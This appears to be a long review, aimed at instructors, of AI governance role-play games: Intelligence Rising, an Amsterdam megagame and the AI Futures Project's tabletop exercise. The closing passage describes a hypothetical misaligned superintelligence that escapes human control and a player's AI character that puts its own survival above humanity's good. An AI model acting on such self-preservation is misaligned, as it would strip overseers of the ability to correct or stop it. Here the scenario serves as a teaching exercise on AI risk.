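Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the role-play without fixed rules. Players chose their own roles, and the facilitator decided the outcome of every action. In one game three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment had reached 17.1%, but social services such as a basic income kept most people content. Insiders confirmed that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable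 as people in all areas, and their confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. Avin and colleagues found that this freedom made the scenarios differ so much that it was hard to see any patterns in them.

In late summer 2019 they designed a structured version at a five-day workshop in Oxford. Eight players took fixed roles. Each government had a president and a defence chief, and Tencent and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had a chief executive and a head of AI research. A new technology tree showed what research could lead to. During the pandemic the game moved online, where teams talked on Discord and shared Google Slides. The online version added victory conditions, ways for everyone to lose, and a set of "concerns", which are harms from certain uses of AI that players can spend actions to reduce. In-person play resumed in 2022 with the same digital materials.

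A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now runs the game. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, lists Avin among the trustees and shows an income of about £232,000 for the year to April 2024. More than 250 people have taken part in the game, according to a repost of a text by Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. The charity, DeepMind and a British research agency have also presented a separate game about AI in science, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*.

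Intelligence Rising takes most of a teaching day. Even an abbreviated version takes about three hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and Gruetzemacher told the outlet that attempts to shorten it had failed. He prefers to run it in person because online players "tend to lose interest or work on emails". The designers share introductory slides but have kept the facilitator's full rules mostly private, so a university normally has to book one of their facilitators.

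A class without the budget could try the looser version in *AGI development role-playing game*, written by someone who had played with groups in the Netherlands. It has five rounds, each covering three years, and adds a team of AI safety researchers. Every team gets secret goals, resources and weaknesses. In each round, teams have 20 minutes to bargain and may each send the facilitator one private action. They then have ten minutes to announce up to two public actions. There are no dice and no technology tree, so everything depends on the facilitator's judgement, as it did in 2017.

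### One turn

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides for players, describes a session of four to six rounds, each lasting about 30 minutes and representing two years. Teams begin each round by negotiating among their own members and with anyone else who will talk to them. Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public, and writes them in its own words. A government might offer a treaty, block chip exports or hack a rival, and a company might lobby against a law or open a research centre abroad.

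Because of the two-action limit, a government that wants to regulate a company, reassure an ally and defend its networks in the same two years has to drop one of the three.

Each team also assigns all its "talent", a score that stands for researchers, data and computing power. Talent can go to basic research, which opens new parts of the technology tree, or to products and capabilities that are already open. A team can keep this research and one of its two policy actions secret.

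All the teams commit to their actions before learning what the others chose. The facilitator then resolves the actions together, handling secret ones privately, and describes how the world has changed. Committing in this way is the main difference from a discussion around a table. A government may use both its actions to win support for a research freeze in the same round that a company breaks it, and neither team can take its move back.

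Six-sided dice decide whether an attempt succeeds, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. In the 2019 version a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If a single success is enough, the chances are these:

| Dice on a project | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 91% |

Each extra die adds less to the chance of success than the one before. A company that puts six units of talent on one breakthrough succeeds 91% of the time. If it moves two of them to safety research, its chance falls by 11 percentage points, to 80%. A company with only three units that moves one of them drops from 70% to 56%, a loss of almost 15 points. The laggard therefore loses more than the leader by moving the same share of its talent to safety research. In the debrief, an instructor can show these figures and ask the companies how much they thought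 safety research was reducing their chances.

### The technology tree and the ways a game can end

Early versions of the tree had so many branches that players chose projects at random or settled for something good enough. The online version has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world, and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has levels that unlock products and capabilities. At the first level of the language lane, for instance, a general language model adds one unit of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds one point to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one point of soft power.

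The fourth and last level contains two forms of radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. One is AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues its own goals. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together could do as much as AGI.

Besides talent, every team has a budget and three power scores. Teams use soft power for persuasion, recruitment and law-making, hard power for military action, and cyber power for hacking and defending against it.

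A team can win by safely developing AGI or CAIS, or by getting one of its powers, or its budget, three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. The second route lets a government win an arms race without ever building advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe in their 2025 *Futures* article on the game that states often build up power for this reason.

Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone deploys transformative AI that is not safe enough. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth round. At that pace, it could reach zero in a six-round game before anyone finishes developing transformative AI.

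The last stage is the safety roll. When a team is ready to deploy, the facilitator judges how far its safety research has got, asks in almost every game whether it would rather wait, and then rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe. Facilitators have differed somewhat in how they judge safety. Several teams often reach this point on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and one failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each system had, for illustration, an 80% chance of being safe, two deployments would end well 64% of the time and three about half the time. A race would therefore make the game's world more dangerous even if no team neglected safety.

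### One session, as its players told it

Participants in AI Safety Camp, a training programme, played an online session with Gruetzemacher as game master. He and several of the players later published accounts of it. Two people played the United States, and China, Tencent and Alphabet had one player each.

China's player had played before and saw the shortest way to win. China started with 5 cyber points and the United States with 4, so two more would put China three ahead if the others gained none. The player also expected people from a safety programme to be kind and want a happy ending. From the first round, China secretly invested in cyber power while publicly asking for cooperation and a share of Alphabet's technology.

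The American team spent about six game years on a treaty. It began as a promise to publish all safety research and grew into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the teams negotiated. The United States would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and both countries would keep safety research public. The Americans thought this would halt AI progress in the game, but Gruetzemacher explained that companies no one was playing, such as Sony and OpenAI, would continue their work. Alphabet and Tencent used soft power to persuade those companies to stop, with limited success.

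The American draft required China to promise not to hack anyone and to give up a cyber point. When the Americans hurriedly asked for an amended text, China's player posted one without that clause, and the Americans signed it without noticing. Students who have drafted a treaty in class have probably seen a clause get lost by accident.

China's cyber score then came close to a winning lead. To keep China from reaching it, the American team told Alphabet that it would ignore research by the company on autonomous cyber weapons, which the agreement forbade. Alphabet's player took this opportunity to research human-level decision-making, the last step before AGI. The player wanted to do this in secret but had not understood how secret research worked, and announced it to everyone. The Americans had already used both their actions. One of them wrote that they sat for two minutes without finding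 a way to respond.

China put 3 hard and 7 cyber points into an attack on Alphabet's headquarters and servers. This left Alphabet with a single unit of talent, which under the usual rule gives a one-in-three chance, and its attempt at AGI failed. The Americans offered to submit to Chinese leadership, but their dice roll failed, and a populist president launched a nuclear strike that did not stop China. China's coalition came out ahead, chose the CAIS route, and spent years checking the system before deploying it. Gruetzemacher rolled a ten-sided die to determine whether the system was safe, and it was. The story ended with a Chinese-led communist order and the United States close to collapse.

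The American player's regret is the best teaching material in these accounts. The player sincerely wanted cooperation and already knew about coordination failures, but still helped to cause one by breaking the agreement so that a rival would not win. The player realised only afterwards that a Chinese victory would have been better than everyone losing.

The turning point, however, came from a misunderstanding about the rules. Gruetzemacher thought that Alphabet could plausibly have hidden its project and that dice should have decided whether it did, but the move had caught him off guard. China's player thought that real governments would have been less certain that Alphabet was about to succeed, and that the collapse of the United States would have set off a worldwide recession, which nobody mentioned. In a debrief, the facilitator should ask which surprises came from the role and which came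 from not knowing how to play.

### What three facilitators remember from 43 games

Patterns across sessions are more interesting than any single session, which could have gone many ways. Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for these patterns in 43 games that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin helped run 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15.

Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of eight to twelve people. Seven of these were for university courses, all in the United Kingdom and all paid for. Another seven were for think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and four were for AI companies. In at least ten games most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another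 15 most were training to do so. At most four games had no players of either kind.

The findings are based on structured recollections of the games. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to complete a form that covered the main events and ranked eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements, by how strongly they had featured, but this happened for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also wrote client reports after about a quarter of the games, possibly including some of those 17. For many games, then, the evidence is what three people remembered, sometimes years later.

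Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, summarized each facilitator's forms and led the discussion. The group agreed on three questions: what decision-makers should know, what recurs in play, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. Each facilitator listed answers alone, then all three sorted them into clusters on a virtual whiteboard. Writing the lists separately was a sensible precaution, but the facilitators had compared notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

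They report frequencies in words such as "often" and "in quite a few games", and never as counts. It helps to set each pattern beside the rule or ruling that bears on it:

| What recurs | How often, according to the facilitators | What in the game bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams steal AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events of all | Secret moves and a cyber power score |
| The runner-up attacks the leader before it can deploy | In quite a few games | A rival's deployment can end the game |
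| The Chinese company acts as one with its government | Usual | Players do this without instructions |
| China nationalises its company more easily than the United States does | Usual | Facilitators require extra checks of the American team |
| Governments act late | In most games | Concerns appear only after the technology behind them |
| Somebody breaks a late agreement | Usual, in the few games that have one | A secret choice between complying and defecting |

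The merging of China's government and company is probably the most informative pattern, because no rule requires it. Facilitators present them as separate teams, but the players sit at one table and plan their moves together. American companies mostly side with their government too, but they want something in return, such as lighter regulation, and deceive it more often. By mid-game, the United States and its companies often have a joint body, which may become a public-private partnership towards the end.

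Students learn much less from the nationalisation pattern. When an American team tries to take over a company, the facilitator may demand an extra roll for opposition in Congress or for a lawsuit. That is a reasonable guess about American politics, but the facilitators built it into the game before they observed it there. The same is true of slow governments, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

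Espionage has its largest effect late in the game. One alliance often leads in AI and the other in cyber power, which gives the second a strong reason to steal from the first. If a theft succeeds on the final turn, both blocs hold the same technology, and a team that spent the whole game on safety research faces a rival that can deploy without that research. The leaders sometimes pool their cyber power for defence, but a dice roll can still let the theft succeed. The best reason to include theft is that a lesson on racing can easily neglect security.

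In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize the factories that make advanced chips. The invasions slowed American laboratories but did not stop the race, and they left the world less stable.

Late agreements usually fail. In most games the two governments start to negotiate seriously only when someone is about to finish, and they rarely find terms that satisfy both. If they do sign, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply. Defecting is harder the more effort the parties have put into verification, but usually at least one party still defects, typically a team with a lot of research capacity. This rule gives students a practical reason to spend an early action on inspectors, because verification has to be built several turns before it is needed.

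### Pausing early and refusing to wait at the end

According to the facilitators, games end best when players recognise the danger early, build trust over several turns and then sign agreements with strong verification. Players also often prevented catastrophe by deciding to pause AI development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS, though the facilitators admit that this is perhaps less realistic.

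Yet they also report that no team in any of these games delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice almost every time. The two findings are compatible because pauses and delays happen at different points in the game. A pause stops research before the last level of the technology tree opens, when several teams can agree to it and none has to give up a finished system. A team that delays deployment already has the system and could win with its next roll, but waits while rivals try to steal it or finish their own.

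The incentives at those moments differ a great deal. A team that waits at the end takes on all the disadvantages of caution, and it may expect that someone less careful will deploy first. The time limit may matter too, because sessions last a few hours and the facilitator will probably end the story without a team that holds back on the last turn. Real laboratories have no final turn, so the complete absence of delays in the game may overstate how reckless people would be in practice.

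The session with the Singapore Agreement is probably one of the 43, and it complicates the finding because China spent years checking its system before deploying it. China had already beaten its rivals and had little to lose by waiting, so the facilitators may not have counted this as a response to imminent danger. They may also have forgotten it, since the study relies heavily on memory. Either way, the session fits the general argument that teams become careful once nobody can overtake them.

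The early pause is therefore more useful for a governance course to discuss than the end of the game. The better outcomes that facilitators saw came from decisions players made several turns earlier, when the danger still looked remote. A student who concludes that companies will never slow down has generalised from the final turns alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that early action did not guarantee a good outcome, since governments that passed strong safety measures at the start sometimes lost interest later.

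### Playing China and the United States

Players are mostly American or European, and the facilitators noticed that many felt much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. They add that feeling confident in a role does not mean playing it accurately. Even American citizens found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

These doubts are in tension with some of the main results. The facilitators report that Chinese teams acted fairly rationally and consistently, put research effort into safety, and were at least as diligent about it as the American government. When China won, the players had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. Over the years the facilitators, who describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if an agreement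 protected the independence of Western states.

That is a large change of mind to base on role-play. The facilitators saw how British and American players, many of them worried about AI safety, imagine the Chinese government. Players who do not know what a Chinese leader would want may well fall back on what they want themselves, which in this group is often safe AI. The game's rules also help China, which faces no elections and has little trouble taking over its companies. A Chinese team can therefore keep one strategy while the American team starts again.

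The player representing China in the published session behaved differently, making friendly gestures in public while quietly building the means to attack. The player thought this was somewhat like real Chinese diplomacy but too calculating, and guessed that real officials care more about their own position at home. People who have never worked in Beijing can find both a careful and a ruthless Chinese team plausible, and they can't learn from the game which is more realistic.

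Every second turn the facilitator holds a US presidential election, decided by dice and by circumstances such as unemployment or foreign interference. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive. New presidents broke with earlier commitments, other states stopped trusting American promises, and these games tended to end badly. The severity depended on how the players portrayed the president, which the facilitators thought reflected real uncertainty about what such a president would do.

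In the published session, one of the American players wondered whether they were modelling a real administration or playing an altruist who had slipped into the government. Players like that may find it hard to portray a Republican president as anything but a threat to the treaty. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that the outlook for responsible development was "really not looking good at the moment". Since then, a Republican administration has opened an AI dialogue with China, a modest step but one that the pattern in the games gave no reason to expect.

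An instructor can reduce the problem by giving the Chinese team a briefing drawn from Chinese policy documents, or by asking students who know the country to criticise the portrayal afterwards. The instructor can also have one group play a Republican administration and another a Democratic one with the same events, then ask whether differences in their play came from evidence or caricature.

### Criticisms, and the designers' answers

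Gruetzemacher and colleagues list most of their study's weaknesses themselves. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the article. They acknowledge that they may steer stories in particular directions, that they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks, and that all three are similar in age, gender and academic background. Clients paid for about half the games, and the facilitators received a fixed rate for some of those and worked for free on others.

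They ask readers to bear this in mind and call for other people to build and run similar games, so that teams can compare lessons. They have also been adding facilitators since 2023. Saeri's part in the study helps a little, because he had no games of his own to defend, but he is also a co-author. A stronger check, which would not require changing the game, would be to record some sessions and have outsiders who don't know the designers' expectations code what happened.

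The narrow range of players is another difficulty. They came mainly through word of mouth and tended to be young, well educated and well off, and 21 of the 43 games were in the United Kingdom. The authors reply that expert players make the actions more realistic, and they would like to compare results from other parts of the world. But expertise in AI can also make play less realistic, because someone who has read a great deal about AI safety may play a defence minister as though the minister had too.

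This bias weakens some findings and strengthens others. Players' existing worry about AI risk is an obvious alternative explanation for why Chinese teams invest in safety, and for why somebody champions safety in almost every game. But it makes the refusal to delay deployment more striking. If people who arrived concerned about unsafe AI still took the risk of deploying it, a less concerned group would probably not have been more patient, unless they cared less about winning.

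The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than their own median estimates, so that players would come away thinking that progress might be quicker than they had expected. The fast pace is also practical, because if transformative AI arrives within a decade or so, players can use today's politics instead of inventing those of 2060. Avin and colleagues conceded in 2020 that experts disagree strongly about such timelines, and said they explain the game's bias towards fast progress in every debrief.

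The designers later added a stronger reply, writing that the speeded-up schedule had, to their "chagrin", proved surprisingly accurate for the years up to 2024. This is a fair defence of the lower levels of the tree, but it does not settle how quickly, or whether, the last level follows, and the ending of every game depends on that. When students see AGI arrive in the fifth turn, they are seeing the result of an assumption. The debrief is the right place to explain this, preferably with a range of forecasts on the screen.

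The original choice of teams has also become dated. The designers modelled large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but start-ups built many of the leading systems. They have since changed the teams, and Axios mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek as possible ones. Smaller states, international bodies and the public still have no team. The designers reply that in the early free-form games, teams without advanced research or direct power to regulate it had few moves and seldom affected the outcome. But the facilitator decided what those teams could achieve, so this evidence partly reflects the designers' own view of who matters. A course on international governance could reasonably add a European or Indian team to see what moves it finds.

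### The missing study of the players

All these findings come from the people running the game, and whether it teaches the players anything is a separate question. CSER's stated aims include making transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams and students of AI governance. The facilitators believe the game works. They report large changes in players' beliefs, more humility about planning, and a better sense of other people's constraints, and they say many players learned how much cybersecurity and computing power matter.

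They present these only as impressions from talking to players during and just after play. They also saw players' worries shift during a session from privacy and disinformation to catastrophic risk, which they take as evidence that the game broadens people's view. But the technology tree produces more dangerous systems as the turns go by, so the worries of anyone paying attention to the game would have changed.

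The designers have collected better evidence. CSER describes observing play and surveying participants before and after the game, and promised a series of academic papers "shortly". According to the article in *Futures*, a separate study using surveys and interviews is under way, but it does not appear to have been published yet. Comparing the same players before and after an afternoon's game will need some care, because they know what the organisers hope they will say, and a survey on the day cannot show what they remember a term later. The seven university games would be the most useful to follow up, since the courses must have had students who missed the session or classes from other years to compare with.

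In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a chart of policies that draws on the growing research into how governments might regulate the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with this tree out of their analysis, and there may be no published study of them. Such a study would be worth doing because Gruetzemacher and colleagues complain that government players struggle to think of inventive rules and react only after harm has occurred. If teams with the policy tree act earlier, part of the slowness in the older games came from players not knowing what a government could do.

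## Age of Intelligence, a thirty-player game in Amsterdam

On 3 December 2024, thirty students, lecturers and other professionals spent an afternoon at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences playing Age of Intelligence, in which players act as states and technology companies that bargain over AI. It is a megagame, a game for several dozen players in many teams, run in one room by several facilitators or one game master. Most sessions of Intelligence Rising have eight to twelve players, so one facilitator can follow nearly all of the play. With thirty players, nobody can follow everything, and each player has to act on whatever part of the story has reached them.

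The megagame format comes from officer training. According to Megagame Maker's *In the Beginning*, Paddy Griffith, a senior lecturer at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, ran large, multi-team wargames for his students in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His Vietnam wargame of April 1982, for about 30 players, was the first to be called a megagame. Hobby clubs later took up the format. Their umpires, called "Control", make many of the rulings on the spot. The College of Charleston compares a megagame to Model United Nations, but with an underlying story and secret personal aims that may conflict with those of a player's own team.

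### An afternoon in nine rounds

Five teams played nations and technology companies, and single players took the roles of an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. According to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence*, the organisers' account, the advanced economies started with larger research budgets and more talent, while emerging nations had to pursue development with limited means. The organisers' account lists one journalist and three hours of play, but *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education* (Palha, Bouwer and colleagues, 2025) reports two press players and about four hours.

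A nation's main task was to win its citizens' trust, and a company's was to develop AI and sell it at a profit. Each team had a map with a "trust track" showing how much its citizens or shareholders trusted it. Every player also opened a sealed sheet detailing their own and their team's goals. Players paid for everything with cards for money, people, energy and data, which they handed over when they made a deal.

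Teams had to meet at their own tables in every other round. In the other rounds, players could go to other teams, to a research table with a list of possible AI applications and their ethical problems, or to a world council that dealt with global crises. The rules limited who could move where, though the press and the activist had more freedom than other players.

To do anything important, a player described the plan to a Control, who judged whether it was plausible, whether it suited the role and whether the team had put enough resources into it. Dice then decided the outcome. Teams had goals but no victory condition, and a Master Control decided when the game ended. A team could not lose by coming second, as it can in Intelligence Rising when a rival deploys first. Profit, scarce cards and limited time pushed players to cut corners, so a teacher covering the race between states would have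 to add a reward for coming first.

Palha and colleagues give the example of a nation whose ageing population is raising health care costs. A company offers to monitor patients at home. The research table shows that this takes two technologies, connected sensors and machine learning. The company has one of them and spends money, data and energy on the other. Before the dice roll, it must explain to a Control how it will protect patients' data and prevent measurement errors from harming them. Later the Master Control announces that the next round will include a check on personal data, which will cost money. Teams then hurry to switch to anonymised data or to develop applications that anonymise it.

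The advance warning gives a company that ignored privacy a whole round to fix the problem before the check. An instructor who wants to teach verification could announce the first check but not the second, then ask in the debrief which of them changed what companies did in the earlier rounds.

The game master, Karel Millenaar, also introduced shocks. In one, a cyberattack grounded all air traffic, so teams could no longer send their representatives round the room. The rule is clever because it cuts off communication when teams most need it. A class that has written a clause on AI incidents could use the same shock to test whether the clause still works when diplomats cannot meet.

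The organisers also describe a dilemma relevant to AI agreements, in which a nation must decide whether to share its advanced safety protocols with competitors to prevent a possible catastrophe. They do not report what the teams chose. Palha and colleagues studied the players' experience and say almost nothing about which deals held or how the story ended. The game therefore has no published findings on when agreements fail, like those the facilitators of Intelligence Rising drew from their sessions.

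### What a crowded room adds, and what it costs

Five teams, the press and an activist can form 21 pairs, compared with six in a game with four teams, and many of those pairs can talk at the same time. Four of the nine rounds seem to have been free for talks between teams, so a player who had one long conversation in each would have taken part in four and heard about the rest second-hand, from a teammate or the journalist. For example, a player in a government may have to judge whether a company's rumoured product exists from what a colleague heard from a third country. In a smaller game, the facilitator has to create much of this uncertainty by keeping actions secret.

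The design needs many staff, with one Control for each nation or company and a Master Control. That makes six people for five teams, or a fifth of everyone in the room. Some Controls found the role dull. One recalled in the evaluation questionnaire spending the free rounds on administration and thinking up ideas while the players were elsewhere. Another found steering the group hard work, though a third enjoyed it more the longer it went on. A teacher who recruits students as Controls should probably treat this as a different exercise from playing. The five team Controls may also judge similar plans differently, and in a noisy room nobody is likely to notice.

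Preparation took about eight months. According to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Megagames* (2024), the team first met in April 2024. It planned to adapt an existing game, but after trying two, it designed its own. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Megagames as a Methodology to Enhance Global Awareness (MEGA)* lists eight people on the project, which had a grant from March to December. The team ran a short pilot in October and a playtest with fewer than ten people a week before the full game.

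Confusion, the third drawback, had already appeared in the pilot. Bouwer's *Piloting the Megagame at Society 5.0 Festival* describes a 50-minute session in which four teams had time for only two rounds. Eight of the ten people who filled in a questionnaire were satisfied, but several players did not know their goals or what to do with the things on the table, and many thought there was too much to read. Bouwer concluded that a full game needs at least three hours so that players can see the effects of their earlier actions.

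Hobbyists tolerate confusion well. *The Gallic Wars Megagame*, by Palha and Webb, two members of the team, describes a game about Caesar's wars in Gaul that some 40 people played from ten in the morning until about four, without a break. The rules were unclear and hardly any of the players Palha and Webb spoke to had prepared, but only one player dropped out, saying that role-play was not for him and he preferred games with clear rules. These people, however, had chosen to spend their Saturday there. A compulsory course would have more students like the man who left, and they would have to stay.

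### How the players described it

Palha and colleagues wanted to know how a university could use megagames to create immersive experiences that teach people about global issues. They chose a phenomenological method, which studies how people experienced an event. After the game, 28 of the 30 participants answered 22 questions about their background, what they liked and disliked, when they felt engaged or disengaged, what they had learned, and whether they would use such a game themselves. Most of the questions relevant here were open-ended, but those on AI and ethics were multiple choice.

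The researchers first analysed each person's answers and then compared them across the group. They coded passages, grouped the codes into categories and then into themes, and checked the themes against the original answers. Two of them coded part of the material separately and settled their differences by discussion. The first author then coded the rest, and the third author reviewed the coding. The researchers give no figure for how often the two coders agreed. They also do not say how many players made each kind of remark, so readers can learn what kinds of experience occurred but seldom how common they were.

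Players found negotiation and contact with other people most engaging. One liked seeing how much the teams depended on one another, and another felt most involved when cooperating with other countries to prevent a war. Players also enjoyed arguing for a plan in front of a Control, because everything the team had discussed then had to make sense to someone outside it. This is useful in a policy course, where students often defend a proposal only to people who already agree with it.

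Several answers mention opposing views. One player described the game as a fun way to learn about different perspectives, and another noticed how many different interests the parties had in data safety and regulation. These remarks fit the game's aims well, but they don't show whether players understood the reasons for those differences, because players did not have to explain another side's position in the questionnaire.

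Palha and colleagues' abstract stresses experiences connected with moral values, but the paper has less evidence of these than the abstract suggests, and none of its five themes is about values. The best evidence comes from other sources. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences reports that one player told the team in an interview that it is easy to let morals slide when there are material goals to reach. In the pilot, someone who had played "the bad guy" realised how easily one can argue from innovation and forget the downsides. Both seem to have felt the pressure that payoff tables describe. But the design of the game may also explain what they felt, because players could count their cards, while an ethical problem usually counted against a player only when a Control asked about it.

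Players were confused in December, as they had been in the pilot. Many had trouble with the rules, setting priorities or developing their first products, and some felt they did not know enough about AI. One complained of too much freedom: "Everything can be done but that blocks me sometimes". Another asked for a dashboard showing each team's progress. Others liked the openness, including the lack of a winner. Players who had been lost at the start often said they became engaged around the middle, once they had understood their role or finished something. Palha and colleagues conclude that the game's length was therefore crucial. They may be right, but since nobody played a shorter version of the full game with better instructions, it is hard to know how much of the afternoon players spent recovering from a poor start.

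### What they said they had learned

Eleven of the 28 respondents said they had learned something about AI and ethics, ten said a little, and seven said they had learned nothing. Nobody chose "a lot". The researchers also listed ten abilities and asked participants whether they agreed that they had each one after the game, disagreed, or already had the knowledge. Palha and colleagues give percentages, which convert into these numbers of people for six of the ten:

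| Ability after the game | Agreed | Disagreed | Already had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe an ethical issue about the environment | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| Describe one about privacy or data governance | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Describe one about transparency | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Describe one about accountability | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Describe one about diversity or fairness | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Explain and justify ways to reduce ethical risks | 6 | 13 | 9 |

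Excluding those who already had the knowledge, 11 of 13 agreed on the environment and 10 of 12 on privacy, but only 7 of 18 on accountability, possibly because energy and data were cards in the players' hands and accountability was not. With so few people this is only a guess, but a designer could easily test it. If it is right, a game meant to teach verification should include inspectors that teams must buy.

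The last row is the most discouraging. The game was meant to teach, among other things, ways of reducing risk, and companies had to explain theirs to a Control before they could act. Even so, 13 of the 28 said they could not explain and justify such measures. Politeness towards the hosts would have made players more likely to say they could, so these replies are probably more trustworthy than the favourable ones.

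The favourable answers show only that people felt able to do something. Nobody tested them before or after the game, and their agreement does not establish that the game was the cause. They answered soon after playing, so the results cannot show what they remembered a month later. No comparison group spent the same four hours in a seminar or reading the EU's principles for trustworthy AI, which the game used, so the study cannot show whether the megagame taught more or less than ordinary teaching. At least three of the 28 were Controls, whose experience differed from the players', and the participants had chosen to come. The biographies published with *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education* show that its authors worked on the project, which Palha coordinates, so they were assessing their own game. The very high response rate is a strength, because few disappointed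 participants could have been left out of the results.

Research on other educational megagames does not fill the gap. Palha and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which a climate megagame raised participants' awareness, but they say existing work gives little insight into how people learn during play. In *Advanced Gamification to Enhance Lifelong Learning*, Caudillo Melgoza and Caudillo-Melgoza surveyed only a dozen Mexican students and left evaluation of the simulation itself for later.

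### Interviews and later classes

The team also interviewed eleven participants. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Evaluation MEGA project* says the interviews are still being analysed and that a paper will be posted on the project's website. The conference paper, published in autumn 2025, reports only the questionnaire results. By late 2026 the interview results did not appear to have been published, apart from the few remarks in the organisers' account. They would be useful because an interviewer can ask players exactly what changed their minds.

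Several lecturers at the university wanted to play the game with their own students, but there seems to be no published account of a class that did. The project also promised a handbook for teachers, but its page lists only the blog posts. The participants' answers suggest why the game may have been slow to spread. Six said they would use a megagame in their work, six said they would not, and sixteen had doubts, mostly about the time and organisation it would take and the difficulty of adapting it. One thought the return was rather low for the effort. According to Palha and colleagues, teachers saw the format mainly as a way to raise awareness or introduce a topic. One teacher who feared that the game would be too hard for students suggested showing them two rounds first, perhaps on video. This would also have helped the players who spent the first hour in December working out what to do.

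## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise on superintelligence

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, one player takes the role of the AI, whereas in the games described so far, teams build, sell or regulate AI. The project, a small American non-profit that forecasts AI development, became known in April 2025 for its month-by-month scenario *AI 2027*, and the exercise starts players in the middle of that scenario.

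The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents do more and more of its research. By mid-2027 they have automated most of it, and progress runs at ten times the normal speed. China steals one of the models, and the two governments begin to treat data centres as military assets. By the end of the year a superintelligence exists that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Qubit, points out that both of the scenario's endings are grim. In one, people lose control of their machines, and in the other, a few executives and politicians hold more power than anyone in history.

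### The opening position and the clock

The exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and is running its own copy. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the forecasters chose this date because they consider it the last point in their story that comes anywhere near a robust prediction. They doubt that any government will intervene in a major way before then. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, which they leave to the players.

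A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to a local session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists the roles as the US government, a leading AI company (with separate players for its management and safety team), China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator, whom the Montréal group calls "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is truly uncertain.

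The exercise differs from Intelligence Rising mainly in how AI advances. In Intelligence Rising, a laboratory has to assign talent to a breakthrough and roll for it, whereas in this exercise AI improves on the schedule of *AI 2027* unless the players act to stop it. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and represents one to three months. Superintelligence is roughly nine months away at the start, so the players have between three and nine turns. A four-hour session fits eight at most, even without a briefing or debrief. Given the short timeline, it is unsurprising that most sessions end with somebody developing superintelligence.

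Other outcomes vary more. The AI Futures Project reports that cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have escalated to a world war. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with power. Like the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, the project gives no counts.

The clock also shows how little time a company has for safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and used to work at OpenAI, once asked about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own research. He then asked how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit reports that the typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which makes one month, or at most one turn of the game. A student who plays the chief executive and gives up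 a whole turn for safety work is therefore at least as careful as that audience expected a real company to be.

### Steven Adler's afternoon as the AI

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dozen people took part, chosen by the organisers for their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Adler played the AI. Others played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the project ran the session.

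Adler's first task was to roll dice to find out what his character, an AI, valued. The rule reflects his and the designers' belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones might turn out well or badly. He rolled badly. His character was not evil, but it had to put its own survival ahead of the good of humanity whenever the two conflicted. It grew more capable every round, including at training its successors.

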